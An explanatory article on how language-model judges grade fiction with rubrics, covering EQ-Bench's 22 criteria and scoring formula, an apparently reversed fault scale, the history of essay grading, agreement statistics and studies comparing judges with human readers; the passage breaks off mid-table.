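# Scoring Fiction by Rubric: How Language-Model Judges Handle Pacing, the Pull to Read On and Earned Emotion

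## What is a rubric-anchored judge, and why is one used on fiction?

A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading a text. Teachers use rubrics to grade school essays. Researchers now also give them to large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to grade stories. An LLM judge is a model prompted or trained to grade text this way. It takes in the story and the rubric and returns a number for each criterion, usually with written comments.

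A rubric is a list of criteria, each naming a single quality or fault, such as "weak dialogue". Some rubrics also include anchors, which are descriptions or sample texts that show what a given score on a criterion means. A rubric-anchored judge is an LLM that must grade by a rubric rather than give a general impression. Developers use the grades to rank models by how well they write fiction, and increasingly to train new ones.

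### One story from prompt to total

EQ-Bench's *Sample Outputs*, a page from a public creative writing benchmark, shows the whole process. One prompt asks for a chapter of classic science fiction in the style of Isaac Asimov. Arthur Neegan, a mining engineer on Mars, has found a huge vein of a precious metal under his land. An armed escort takes him off-world, where an unknown party makes him an offer. The chapter should be 1,000 words long, consist mostly of dialogue and hint at a larger intrigue.

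GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the chapter. In it, a diplomat named Valeria Sorn offers Arthur protection in exchange for control of the vein. He asks a few questions and agrees to hear more, and the chapter ends with the thought that the game has only just begun.

A different model, GLM-5.3, then graded the chapter on 22 criteria, each out of 20. It wrote comments before giving scores, praising the chapter for following the brief in clean, readable prose and criticizing its stock characters, stiff dialogue and a "groan-worthy cliché" at the end. It also wrote that Arthur "capitulates almost immediately". The scores included 18 for coherence, 16 for adherence to instructions, 10 for overall reader engagement, 9 for emotional engagement and 7 for emotional complexity. The total was 53.2 out of 100.

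Anyone can recompute the overall score from the scores on the 22 criteria. Nine of the criteria name faults, so each of their scores is subtracted from 20 before all 22 are averaged, and the average is then multiplied by five. The thirteen merit scores add up to 156 and the nine reversed fault scores to 78, for a total of 234. The average is therefore 10.64, and the overall score is 53.2.

The fault scores don't seem to match the judge's comments, though. The judge called the prose clean but gave it 15 for "purple prose", and called the dialogue stiff but gave it only 8 for "weak dialogue". The scores fit the comments better if 20 means "free of this fault", in which case the chapter should have scored 58.6. We can't tell from one story which way the judge was scoring, but the total differs by five points depending on the answer.

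### One grade or many, one story or two

The judge graded the Azra chapter (Azra is the metal) on each criterion separately. A judge can also give one overall grade. Specialists in educational testing call the first kind of rubric analytic and the second holistic. In *Autorubric*, a software framework for building LLM judges, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) prefer the analytic kind. Separate scores let a researcher check which criteria the judge grades consistently, and they show a developer what to fix.

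Separate scores also partly protect against the halo effect, in which one strong impression affects the marks for everything else. They protect less if the judge gives all the scores at once, so Rao and Callison-Burch's software sends each criterion to the judge as a separate request. A criterion can be a yes-or-no question, a scale, or a choice among unordered categories. Some rubrics have far fewer than 22 criteria; *LLM Review* (2026), on feedback among story-writing models, used five, each scored from 0 to 5.

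In both of these cases the judge grades one text by itself, which is called pointwise scoring. In a pairwise comparison, it reads two stories and picks the better one. Enough of these choices produce a ranking, much as chess results produce ratings, without anyone having to decide what a score such as 13 out of 20 means. However, the winner of a pair may still be a poor story. LLM judges also tend to favour a story because of its position in the pair, so careful researchers run each pair in both orders.

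### Why grade fiction this way

One prompt can lead to any number of good stories, so fiction can't be checked against a single correct answer, as a sum can, or with tests, as a program can. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for judges of creative writing, starts from this fact. Expert readers can judge the stories, but hiring them costs far too much at the scale on which models produce text.

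Training can require thousands of gradings, more than a panel of editors could do overnight or for the price of a model judge. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several stories for the same prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write like the high scorers. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way for 160 steps, with eight prompts per step and six stories per prompt, one of them by a human author. That comes to about 7,700 gradings, if the reported batch size counts prompts. Their judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, cost about $60 for the run, or less than a cent a story.

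The usual alternative is a reward model, a model trained on human preferences to score text. Rajendhran and colleagues object that a reward model gives a single number, which makes it hard to tell which qualities of the writing improved, and that its training data become outdated as the writing model changes. They also wrote a longer rubric because they thought the descriptions and anchors in existing benchmark rubrics were too limited for training.

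### Composition scales and essay-grading machines

Anchors are more than a century old. By the end of the nineteenth century, American schools were examining pupils in writing on a large scale, but teachers gave the same composition very different marks. In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed a way to measure quality in *A Scale For Measuring the Merit Of English Writing*. He asked 110 competent people to pick the better composition from pairs of school compositions. Of these, 83 judged specimen 627 better than specimen 570, and 82 judged 570 better than 603. He argued that the two gaps in merit were therefore about equal, just as two small differences in length are equal if experts detect them equally often.

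His colleague Milo Hillegas published a full scale in 1912. One unit was the difference in quality that 75 out of 100 experts would rank correctly, so the scale rested on pairwise comparisons. Teachers were to use it pointwise, by comparing a pupil's composition with the samples and reading off the nearest value. In *Notes on the Significance and Use of the Hillegas Scale*, Thorndike applied the same procedure to passages by famous authors, with 160 judges. A passage by Washington Irving scored 8.22 and one by Thackeray 6.5, level with the work of two high-school pupils. Thorndike expected that if careful judges graded a composition worth 5.7, a quarter would put it below 4.7 and another quarter above 6.7.

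That was too much error for the schools. According to *Large-Scale Writing Assessment Practices and the Influence of Objectivity*, a history of American school testing, teachers with scales were as inconsistent as teachers without them, and by 1930 research on grading actual compositions had almost stopped. Schools turned to multiple-choice tests, and two terms from psychological testing came into use with them. *Reliability* is how far repeated or independent gradings of the same text agree. *Validity* is how far the evidence supports treating a score as a measure of the quality it names. To illustrate the difference, the same history describes someone using a thirteen-inch string to measure a foot and getting the same wrong length every time.

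Essay tests returned after the war, and readers still disagreed about the grades. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 readers, among them English teachers, scientists, editors and lawyers, grade 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-point scale. Of those papers, 94% received at least seven of the nine grades. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement about which papers are better and 0 is no relation. Testing companies raised the correlation by training readers together on sample essays until their marks converged.

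Page's *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* described a project that began in 1964 at the University of Connecticut. His program counted 30 surface features of an essay, such as its length, number of commas and average word length, and weighted them to predict the grades teachers had given. On 272 high-school essays, the predictions correlated at 0.71 with the judgment of four teachers. In a further check, Page printed the correlations among the four teachers and the program, which ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, without identifying which judge was the program.

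Page's program predicted the teachers' grades for creativity about as well, although it largely ignored word order. Page called a quality that matters to a reader a "trin" and the countable stand-in for it a "prox". A pupil who learned the proxes could presumably have raised the grade by using longer words and more commas. An LLM judge takes in far more of a story than Page's program did, but we still have to ask what its score stands in for.

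### Experts without criteria

Psychologists who study creativity took the opposite approach and dropped the criteria. Teresa Amabile set out the consensual assessment technique in 1982. It uses a circular definition, in which a product is creative to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree that it is. Under the rules in *Consensual Assessment* (Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller, 2011), judges must know the domain and work alone, without training or stated criteria. They rate the works against one another, not against an absolute standard, and each judge sees the works in a different random order.

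The researcher then checks the judges' agreement with a formula. If *n* judges correlate with one another at *r* on average, the reliability of their pooled rating is

*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

and 0.70 or more is usually acceptable. Hennessey and colleagues add a bold claim, that agreement among appropriate judges simply *is* validity here, because the definition leaves nothing else for validity to be.

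The result then depends on who counts as an "appropriate" judge. In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) asked ten published poets and 106 students to rate 205 very short science-fiction poems for creativity. The students' pooled ratings had a reliability of 0.935, higher than the poets' 0.832. But the two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.22, so if the poets are the standard, the students' ratings were reliable but not valid.

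The figure for the students is high largely because there were so many of them. Working backwards with the formula gives an average correlation of about 0.12 between two students, compared with about 0.33 between two poets. The figure for a panel of ten students would be only 0.575. Kaufman and colleagues concluded from this that the students were not reliable either. Averaging the scores of enough people, or enough runs of one judge, can give a very consistent result even when the scores measure the wrong thing.

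Rated samples may help close the gap between non-expert and expert judges. Hennessey and colleagues report an experiment by Dollinger and Shafran, who first showed non-expert judges 16 drawings along with the ratings experts had given them. The non-experts' ratings of a second set of drawings then correlated with the experts' at 0.91. This is essentially anchoring, though it used drawings rather than fiction, and examples rather than written criteria.

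*Random Forest Predicts Human Ratings of Creative Stories* (2026) still calls Amabile's technique a "gold standard", but the technique has weaknesses that make a rubric attractive. Panels often need ten or more experts, and *Divergent semantic integration (DSI)*, a paper on the automatic scoring of narratives, objects that the experts never state what they were looking for. A rubric does state its criteria, but they may not capture what the experts were responding to, and Amabile's own method is based on the suspicion that they can't.

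### The statistics of agreement

Studies of LLM judges report agreement in several different units, and the same data can look good in one and poor in another.

*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the story that readers preferred. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the 73% that Fein and colleagues report for the best untrained judge in their test is less impressive than it sounds.

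*Rank correlation* measures how closely two graders agree on the order of a set of stories. It runs from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical). Suppose readers rank four stories A, B, C, D and the judge ranks them A, B, D, C. The two orders agree on five of the six pairs of stories. *Kendall's tau* is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total, which here is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. *Spearman's rho*, which is 0.80 here, is based on how far each story moves between the rankings and gives large moves more weight. Tau is usually lower than rho for the same rankings, so the two are not interchangeable. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found a tau of 0.01, or almost no relation, between a model's scores for surprise and people's.

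*Fleiss' kappa* measures how much three or more raters agree when sorting texts into categories, after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Suppose three readers each answer yes or no to "is this ending earned?" for ten stories, and all three agree on seven. Across all pairs of readers and all stories, the agreement rate is 80%. If half of all the answers were yes, chance alone would give 50%, and kappa would be (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.60. If 90% of the answers were yes, chance would give 82%, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of −0.11, because readers who say yes to nearly everything will often agree whatever the stories are like.

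*Krippendorff's alpha* is a similar measure, but it can handle missing ratings and numerical scales, where a 15 against a 16 is a smaller disagreement than a 15 against a 3. It compares the typical disagreement between scores for the same story with the typical disagreement between any two scores in the whole set. If the average squared gap is 7 for the same story and 25 for the whole set, alpha is 1 − 7/25, or 0.72. Again, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Cronbach's alpha, the statistic behind Kaufman and colleagues' 0.935, is a different measure. It describes the reliability of a panel's pooled rating and rises as the panel grows, whereas Krippendorff's alpha does not rise just because a researcher adds more raters of the same kind.

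## How are criteria anchored and turned into a score?

EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3, the benchmark behind the Azra grades, has 32 writing prompts. Each model answers every prompt three times, so a judge grades 96 stories per model, all on the same 22 criteria. According to LLM Stats' leaderboard page, *Creative Writing v3*, the benchmark also compares stories in pairs and turns the results into chess-style Elo ratings. LLM Stats presumably mixed the two kinds of score when it ranked Grok-4.1 Thinking first with "172190.0%", an Elo rating of about 1722, and a Qwen model third with 87.5%, a rubric score out of 100.

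The judge has changed over time. Surge AI, which has its own writing benchmark, described it as a Claude 3.7 model. Claude Sonnet 4 came next, and selfhypnosis-ai's *Model Card*, which documents a small judge model, attributes the labels in one EQ-Bench dataset to Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6. By November 2026, some of the benchmark's sample pages listed GLM-5.3 at low reasoning effort as the judge. The criteria stayed the same, but scores from different judges may not be comparable.

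### The 22 criteria

EQ-Bench gives the criteria as a single list. They fall roughly into seven groups, though a few could go in more than one.

| Concern | Merits | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| Following the prompt | Adherence to Instructions | |
| Characters and dialogue | Believable Character Actions; Nuanced Characters | Weak Dialogue |
| Prose | Consistent Voice/Tone of Writing; Imagery and Descriptive Quality; Elegant Prose; Sentences Flow Naturally | Tell-Don't-Show; Purple Prose; Overwrought |
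| Emotion | Emotionally Engaging; Emotionally Complex; Well-earned Lightness or Darkness | Incongruent Ending Positivity; Unearned Transformations |
| Structure | Coherent | Meandering |
| Originality | | Unsurprising or Uncreative |
| General quality | Overall Reader Engagement; Overall Impression | Amateurish |

In the published gradings, the criteria are labels without descriptions. A few are fairly specific, such as "Incongruent Ending Positivity", which at least makes clear that the judge should check whether the ending's cheerfulness fits. But "Elegant Prose" has no description of what separates a 12 from a 15, so the judge has to supply its own standard.

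In practice the judge uses only a small part of the scale. Across seven stories by GPT-4.1-mini, every score for overall impression was 11, 12 or 13 on a scale of 0 to 20. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that LLM judges can settle on one value, such as 3 on a five-point scale, and return tied whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals.

No criterion names pacing or narrative tension, but the judge still comments on them. When EQ-Bench's judge graded the Azra chapter written by gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, it wrote that the middle dragged and the ending felt rushed. The dragging could count under "Meandering", where the chapter got 7. No criterion obviously covers the rushed ending, although it might lower a general score such as "Overall Reader Engagement".

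### Working out the total

"Darkroom Revelations" is another of the GPT-4.1-mini stories. Dani, an art student, is developing photographs late at night with a classmate, Elliot, who tells her that he has been questioning his gender. The thirteen merit scores add up to 178 and the nine fault scores to 116. If *M* is the sum of the merit scores and *F* the sum of the fault scores, the total is

score = (*M* + 180 − *F*) × 5 / 22

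where 180 is the highest possible sum for nine faults. For this story that gives (178 + 64) × 5 / 22, or 55.0, which is the score that EQ-Bench published. Adding the fault scores without reversing them would have given 66.8. The same formula reproduces the published totals of thirteen other stories by GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 to within a tenth of a point.

The arithmetic is therefore clear, but a high fault score may not mean the same thing to the judge as it does in the formula.

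### Which way do the fault scores run?

The formula treats a 20 for "Purple Prose" as very purple prose. The Azra grading suggested the opposite, and so do the grades of other stories on the same page. The judge called the prose of "Love in the Limelight" "functional but flat", which is close to the opposite of purple, yet gave it 16 for purple prose, the highest of the seven stories.

The judge wasn't consistent about this either. It gave "Stolen Moments in Roma" 15 for meandering and wrote that the piece "never meanders badly". It gave "Gone South" 4 for meandering and wrote that the chapter "never meanders". It gave the comedy "My Apocalypse Buddy" 5 for being purple and 5 for being overwrought, and wrote that it was "never purple or overwrought".

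The table gives both possible totals for each story. The last column is inferred from the judge's comments and is least certain for "Darkroom Revelations", where the fault scores all lie between 11 and 15.

| Story by GPT-4.1-mini | Merits | Faults | Published score | Score if faults are added | A high fault score seems to mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gone South | 180 | 91 | 61.2 | 61.6 | bad |
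| My Apocalypse Buddy | 164 | 88 | 58.2 | 57.3 | bad |
| Darkroom Revelations | 178 | 116 | 55.0 | 66.8 | good |
| The Azra Gambit | 156 | 102 | 53.2 | 58.6 | good |
| Stolen Moments in Roma | 156 | 110 | 51.3 | 60.5 | good |
| The Last Outpost | 160 | 117 | 50.7 | 63.0 | good |
| Love in the Limelight | 149 | 116 | 48.4 | 60.2 | good |

The judge seems to have used the scale as the formula requires for only two stories, the top two in the published ranking. If we add the fault scores for the other five, "Darkroom Revelations" moves from third place to first, and the koala story drops from second place to last.

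The mistake is rarer with a stronger writer, but it lowers the score more. GLM-5.3 also graded seven stories that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for the same prompts. In six of them, the fault scores are mostly low and fit the judge's praise. The exception is "Gone South". The judge praised the chapter and noted that the ending had "no false positivity, no unearned transformation", but gave it 18 for incongruent positivity and 17 for unearned transformations. Its merit scores came to 219, and EQ-Bench published a total of 58.7, the lowest of the seven. DeepSeek-R1's Azra chapter got 68.2 with merit scores of only 186. If the fault scores had been added to the merit scores, "Gone South" would have scored 81.8 and come first.

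When a judge reads the fault scale backwards and gives 20 as praise, the story's total is lowered by 5(2*F* − 180)/22 points, where *F* is the sum of its fault scores. The loss is zero when the fault scores average 10, so mediocre stories lose little. Better stories lose more, up to about 41 points when the fault scores reach their maximum total of 180. DeepSeek-R1's "Gone South" lost about 23 points this way, and GPT-4.1-mini's Azra chapter lost about 5.

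The mistake also affects comparisons between models. On these seven prompts, DeepSeek-R1 averages 71.7 and GPT-4.1-mini 54.0, a gap of 17.7 points. Correcting the scores that look reversed raises the averages to 75.0 and 61.2 and narrows the gap to 13.8. About a fifth of DeepSeek-R1's published lead on these prompts may therefore come from the judge reversing the scale more often for GPT-4.1-mini.

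This evidence comes from one judge and fourteen stories, too few to say how common the problem is. It may have started with GLM-5.3, since older gradings look normal. In December 2025, OpenAI's o3 got 88.2 for its Azra chapter. EQ-Bench's judge, which the page doesn't name, praised the writing and gave fault scores between 1 and 5. The gpt-oss-20b chapter, from November 2025, got lukewarm comments and fault scores between 6 and 8.

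The order of the list may contribute. The judge scores nine merits, where higher is better, then nine faults, where lower is better, and then four more merits. A judge that does little reasoning could easily keep treating higher as better when it reaches the faults. Rewording the faults as merits ("Restrained Prose" instead of "Purple Prose") would remove the ambiguity, and so would defining 0 and 20 beside each label.

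### Descriptions, samples, yes-or-no tests and deductions

That sentence would be a minimal anchor. Fuller anchors describe each band of the scale. For dialogue, a rubric might reserve 0 to 5 for characters who mainly explain the plot to each other, and 16 to 20 for characters a reader could identify from their lines alone. Two judges using these bands have the same standard, and neither could mistake 20 for the worst score. But a story may fit two bands at once. If its characters have distinct voices but spend the scene explaining the plot, the descriptions don't settle the score.

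Sample texts avoid some of this by showing the standard instead of describing it, as the Hillegas scale did for school compositions. An earlier version of the EQ-Bench creative writing test, from 2024, gave the judge an example response and detailed scoring instructions along with 36 narrow criteria. EQ-Bench also tested the judges with Judgemark, in which a model had to grade stories by 19 other models. EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* lists "effectively using a multi-criteria numerical scoring system" among the tasks that LLMs typically find hard, which fits the trouble with the fault scores. In fiction, a judge given one good story as a sample may also mark down another good story for being different.

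Yes-or-no tests require much less judgment. The Azra prompt specifies that the chapter begins aboard the transfer vessel, that someone makes Arthur an offer, and that the length is 1,000 words. A judge can check the first two, and a program can count the words. If a test is unreliable, a researcher can see which one. But a story can pass every test and still be dull. EQ-Bench's judge wrote that GPT-4.1-mini's "Darkroom Revelations" "hits every checkbox but rarely transcends them". The story would have received full marks under a rubric made up only of such tests.

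Rao and Callison-Burch's software has the judge choose among a few labelled options and offers no continuous scales. The program converts each choice to a fixed value between 0 and 1. For an ending, the options might be "follows from earlier events" (1), "possible but unprepared" (0.5) and "contradicts earlier events" (0). A researcher can shuffle the options without changing their values, in case the judge tends to prefer whichever comes first.

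The same software gives specified faults negative weights, subtracting a penalty when the judge detects one. The judge only marks whether the fault is present, so it cannot apply a scoring scale in reverse.

A stricter rubric could also require a quotation for every deduction. A program would search the story for the quoted words and cancel the deduction if they weren't there. The same rule would be useful for praise. For DeepSeek-R1's "Stolen Moments in Roma", the judge wrote that Ben, the cautious academic, had earned his transformation because signs of rebellion ran through the story, and it gave "drinking at lunch" as one example. But Ben refuses the wine at lunch, saying that he has a seminar paper to work on, and Alessandra finishes his glass. The judge gave the story only 4 for unearned transformations, partly because of this error. Requiring a quotation might have prevented it.

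Quotation works well for clichés, contradictions and clumsy sentences, but badly for anything missing. The judge's main complaint about GPT-4.1-mini's Azra chapter was that the negotiation lacked tension, and no sentence in the chapter proves that. Unless the rubric adjusts for length, deductions also disadvantage long stories, which contain more sentences to find fault with.

### Criteria written for each prompt

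EQ-Bench applies the same criteria to a space opera and a bookstore romance, but *WritingBench* (Wu et al., 2025) has a model write new criteria for every prompt. WritingBench covers six domains and 100 subdomains, much of it professional or practical writing. It has 1,239 prompts with five criteria each, according to LLM Stats. Wu and colleagues also trained a separate "critic" model to do the scoring.

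There is a good case for writing criteria for each prompt. A greeting card and a legal notice have almost no virtues in common, and even within fiction, "Emotionally Complex" is an odd criterion for a joke about a robot koala. GPT-4.1-mini's koala story scored 8 out of 20 on it, and DeepSeek-R1's much funnier version scored 10. A criterion written for that prompt could instead be whether the mission goes wrong in ways that the characters bring on themselves.

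Wu and colleagues report that their method agreed with human judgments 83% of the time, compared with 65% and 59% for two methods with fixed criteria. Another version of the paper gives 84%, 67% and 58%. This is a large improvement, but the 83% is for the new criteria and the trained critic together, so we can't tell from it alone how much the criteria contributed. The 83% also covers many kinds of writing, and the gain on fiction could be larger or smaller.

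Prompt-specific criteria have two drawbacks for grading stories. First, scores for different prompts no longer measure the same thing. This does little harm when every model answers the same prompts and is graded on the same criteria, but it makes it hard to say what a model's average score measures. The second drawback matters more for fiction. The model that writes the criteria sees only the prompt, not the stories, so its criteria will tend to reward what the prompt asked for, even though the best thing in a story is often something nobody asked for.

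In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) tested how well models write criteria. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, descriptions of four tasks: replying in a conversation, following instructions, summarizing news and summarizing biomedical papers. None of the tasks involved fiction. For each task, a model wrote five to eight criteria on average, each with a name, a definition and a scale, and then used them to score texts that people had already rated.

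The models' criteria looked sensible, and most matched something in the rubrics people had written for the same tasks. Siro and colleagues then had each model score the texts twice, once with the rubric alone and once with scored examples added, and checked whether the two sets of scores agreed. They conclude that models understand their own rubrics better than rubrics written by people.

Their figures give that conclusion little support. Averaged over the five models, the correlation between the two sets of scores on the conversation task was 0.68 with the models' own rubrics and 0.93 with the human ones. The human rubrics also did very slightly better on instruction following and biomedical summaries. The models' own rubrics did better only on news summaries, at 0.81 against 0.71. The study's evidence on consistency therefore gives no general reason to prefer criteria that the judge wrote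 itself.

Its results on sharing rubrics between models are more useful here. When all five models scored conversations with GPT-4o's rubric, they agreed fairly well on depth (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78) and coherence (0.73). Agreement was 0.49 for humor and 0.39 for creativity, which was the lowest of the seven criteria and the closest to what a fiction rubric is meant to measure. For biomedical summaries, agreement was close to chance on nearly every criterion. Judges can interpret a criterion differently even when it has a clear name and a written definition.

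The models' agreement with people also depended on the task. With human-written rubrics and no examples, their scores correlated with human scores at 0.77 to 0.81 for conversations, 0.31 to 0.65 for following instructions, and −0.09 to 0.30 for biomedical summaries. Good results on short chat replies are therefore weak evidence that a model can score a thousand-word story well.

### What averaging assumes

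Even with good anchors, someone has to combine the scores. A plain average like EQ-Bench's assumes that the criteria deserve equal weight, that they are roughly independent, and that a high score on one can make up for a low score on another.

Weighting every criterion equally gives more weight to qualities that have more criteria. Seven of the 22 criteria concern prose, so prose makes up about 32% of the total. Only one concerns originality, so a completely unsurprising story can lose at most about 4.5 points out of 100 for lack of originality, unless the dullness also lowers other scores. There may be good reasons to weight prose seven times as heavily as originality, but here the ratio follows from the number of criteria for each. Explicit weights, as in Rao and Callison-Burch's software, at least make the choice visible.

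Independence matters because averaging is supposed to cancel out errors. If the judge is a little too generous on one criterion and a little too harsh on another, the average of many criteria will be close to right. That fails when the errors go in the same direction. If *k* criteria have errors of similar size that correlate with one another at *ρ* on average, they reduce error only as much as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

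independent criteria would. With 22 criteria and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 1.9. The judge fills in 22 numbers, and we get the protection of about two.

The sample pages aren't enough to determine the real value of *ρ*, but some criteria look like copies of each other. Across the fourteen stories by GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, "Overall Reader Engagement" and "Overall Impression" received the same score eleven times and were never more than one point apart. "Purple Prose" and "Overwrought" were within a point of each other in twelve of the fourteen. Some overlap is expected, since a story that engages readers usually makes a good impression. Still, the second score in each pair adds very little information and doubles the weight of whatever the judge got right or wrong in the first. A reversed fault scale is an extreme case, because it can push nine scores the wrong way at once.

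Compensation is the hardest assumption to defend for fiction. DeepSeek-R1's darkroom romance and its story set in Rome both scored 80.2. The darkroom story earned seven more points for merits (225 to 218), offset by seven more for faults (52 to 45). It scored higher on emotional complexity (16 to 13), while the Rome story was rated less purple and less overwrought. These differences cancel out in the average, but a reader who wanted a moving story would think the darkroom romance was clearly better, and one who dislikes fancy prose would think the same of the Rome story.

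This does little harm in that example because both stories are decent, but the formula sets no minimum for any criterion, so high scores elsewhere can offset even a zero. Suppose GPT-4.1-mini's Azra chapter had made no sense and scored 0 for coherence instead of 18, with everything else unchanged. Its total would have fallen from 53.2 to 49.1, still ahead of the bookstore romance at 48.4. In reality, a nonsensical chapter would lose points on other criteria too, but that depends on the judge because the formula doesn't ensure it.

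A rubric can combine scores in other ways. It can set a minimum, so that any story below 8 for coherence fails whatever its other scores are. It can also use a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, so that one very low score lowers the result sharply. For scores of 18 and 2, the ordinary average is 10 and the geometric mean is 6. Both methods better reflect how one bad flaw can ruin a story for a reader. But they make each score matter more, including the wrong ones. If a judge sometimes reads a criterion backwards, one such mistake could make a good story fail or score far too low.

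## How closely do rubric scores match the judgments of human readers?

Readers often disagree about stories, which limits how closely any judge can match them. In HANNA, for example, a set of 1,056 short stories that researchers use to test automatic scoring, three people rated each story from 1 to 5 on six criteria. *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel, 2024) reports the reliability of their averaged ratings as an intraclass correlation (ICC), where 1 means that another panel of the same kind would give the same scores and 0 means that the scores depend entirely on who did the reading. The ICC was 0.56 for complexity, 0.48 for relevance to the prompt, 0.46 for engagement, 0.34 for empathy, 0.29 for coherence and 0.28 for surprise.

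### The ceiling

Imagine that each story has a true score, the average it would get from an unlimited number of similar readers. A real panel's average is the true score plus an error that depends on which readers the story happened to get. Reliability is the share of the variance in the panel's averages that comes from the true scores. A perfect judge would return the true scores themselves, and its correlation with the panel would be

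√(variance of true scores / variance of panel averages) = √reliability

Even a perfect judge can therefore correlate at most √0.64, or 0.80, with ratings that have a reliability of 0.64. This is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which compares the scores themselves. Kendall's tau, which compares only their order, runs lower. The same judge would get a tau of about 0.59 if the scores roughly follow a bell curve.

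More readers raise the ceiling, because their errors partly cancel out. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) gives the ceiling as

√(*V* / (*V* + *v*/*n*))

where *V* is the variance of the true scores, *v* is the average variance of one reader's ratings around them, and *n* is the number of readers. If *v* is 1.69 times *V*, the ceiling is 0.61 with one reader, 0.80 with three and 0.92 with ten.

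The formula also shows that a popular test of judges is easier to pass than it sounds. Researchers often call a judge good enough if it agrees with people as well as people agree with one another. In the example just given, two readers would correlate with each other at only 0.37, because both make errors, while a perfect judge would correlate with each of them at 0.61. A judge that reaches 0.37 is as good as one typical reader, which may be useful but is well below the maximum. The readers of freshman papers in Diederich, French and Carlton's 1961 study had a median correlation with one another of 0.31, so a perfect judge could have reached about 0.56 against any one of them and 0.98 against the average of all 53.

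The ceiling depends on treating every difference between readers as error. That makes sense if one reader was tired or misread a sentence, but less so if an ending moved one reader and annoyed another, since both may have rated their own response accurately. Readers may also agree about some stories much more than others. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) offers a way to estimate the ceiling in that case, but demonstrates it on ratings of speech quality.

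### Fourteen questions for experts

In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) tried to make expert judgments of fiction repeatable. They asked eight creative-writing experts to propose measures of creativity, received 126, and turned them into 14 yes-or-no tests. They called the result the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, after a standard psychological test of creative thinking. Ten other experts then applied the test to 48 stories, three to a story. Professional authors wrote 12 of the stories, and ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 wrote the other 36.

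The experts' average Fleiss' kappa was 0.41, which is moderate agreement. If about a third of the answers were yes, two experts would have given the same answer about 74% of the time, compared with 56% by chance. They agreed much more strongly on how many tests a story passed, so a total from this rubric is safer to use than any single answer.

The professional stories passed 84.7% of the tests on average. ChatGPT's stories passed 9%, and those by Claude, the best of the three models, passed 30%. With such a large gap in quality, even a crude judge should have agreed somewhat with the experts. But when Chakrabarty and colleagues had three language models apply the same tests to the stories, the correlation between the models' answers and the experts' was close to zero. Those models are now more than three years old, so the result is weak evidence of how well LLM judges perform today.

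Liu, Bahja and Lee (2026) reused the tests in *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts*, changing each yes-or-no question to a scale from 1 to 10. They had three models score long stories on all 14 questions, but dropped one model because it gave a 10 in 93% of cases. The averaged scores of the other two had a reliability (ICC) of only 0.206. The square root of that, about 0.45, is the highest correlation anything could have with those averages. This limit may be a little too low, because this kind of ICC also counts it as disagreement when one model consistently gives higher scores than the other.

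Another model merged the two sets of comments into reviews, giving a dataset of 263,911 stories with scores and comments. Liu and colleagues used it to train smaller models to write such reviews. The small models reproduced their teachers' scores moderately well, with a weighted kappa of about 0.52. (Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance and penalizes large errors more than small ones.) They also completed nearly every review. When the training data included the teachers' reasoning, they completed only 86% to 91% of reviews, mostly because they got stuck repeating the same point.

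None of these figures measures agreement with readers, because no person rated a story at any stage. They measure how well one model imitates others, and those models made mistakes. In a sample of 700 of the merged comments, another model judged only 72.9% to be faithful to the story.

### 200 stories and 115 readers

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi compared a judge with ordinary readers on recent AI fiction. They took 100 human stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum. For another 100 prompts from the forum, they had five models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2) write 20 stories each, of 200 to 500 words. Neither the readers nor the judge knew who had written each story.

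The 115 readers included professors, students and people with no connection to a university. Nearly 65% had a degree, and 105 were native speakers of Italian. They could read each story in English or Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human-written stories, so some readers probably judged those stories in machine translation, which could have made them seem more like the AI-written ones. The judge was Llama-3.3-70B, a freely downloadable model that Meta released in 2024. It scored each of 11 dimensions in a separate request, to limit the halo effect, and scored everything three times.

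The average scores, out of 5, were as follows.

| Dimension | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Effectiveness | 3.32 | 3.48 | 4.61 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Flexibility | 3.04 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.98 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
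| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
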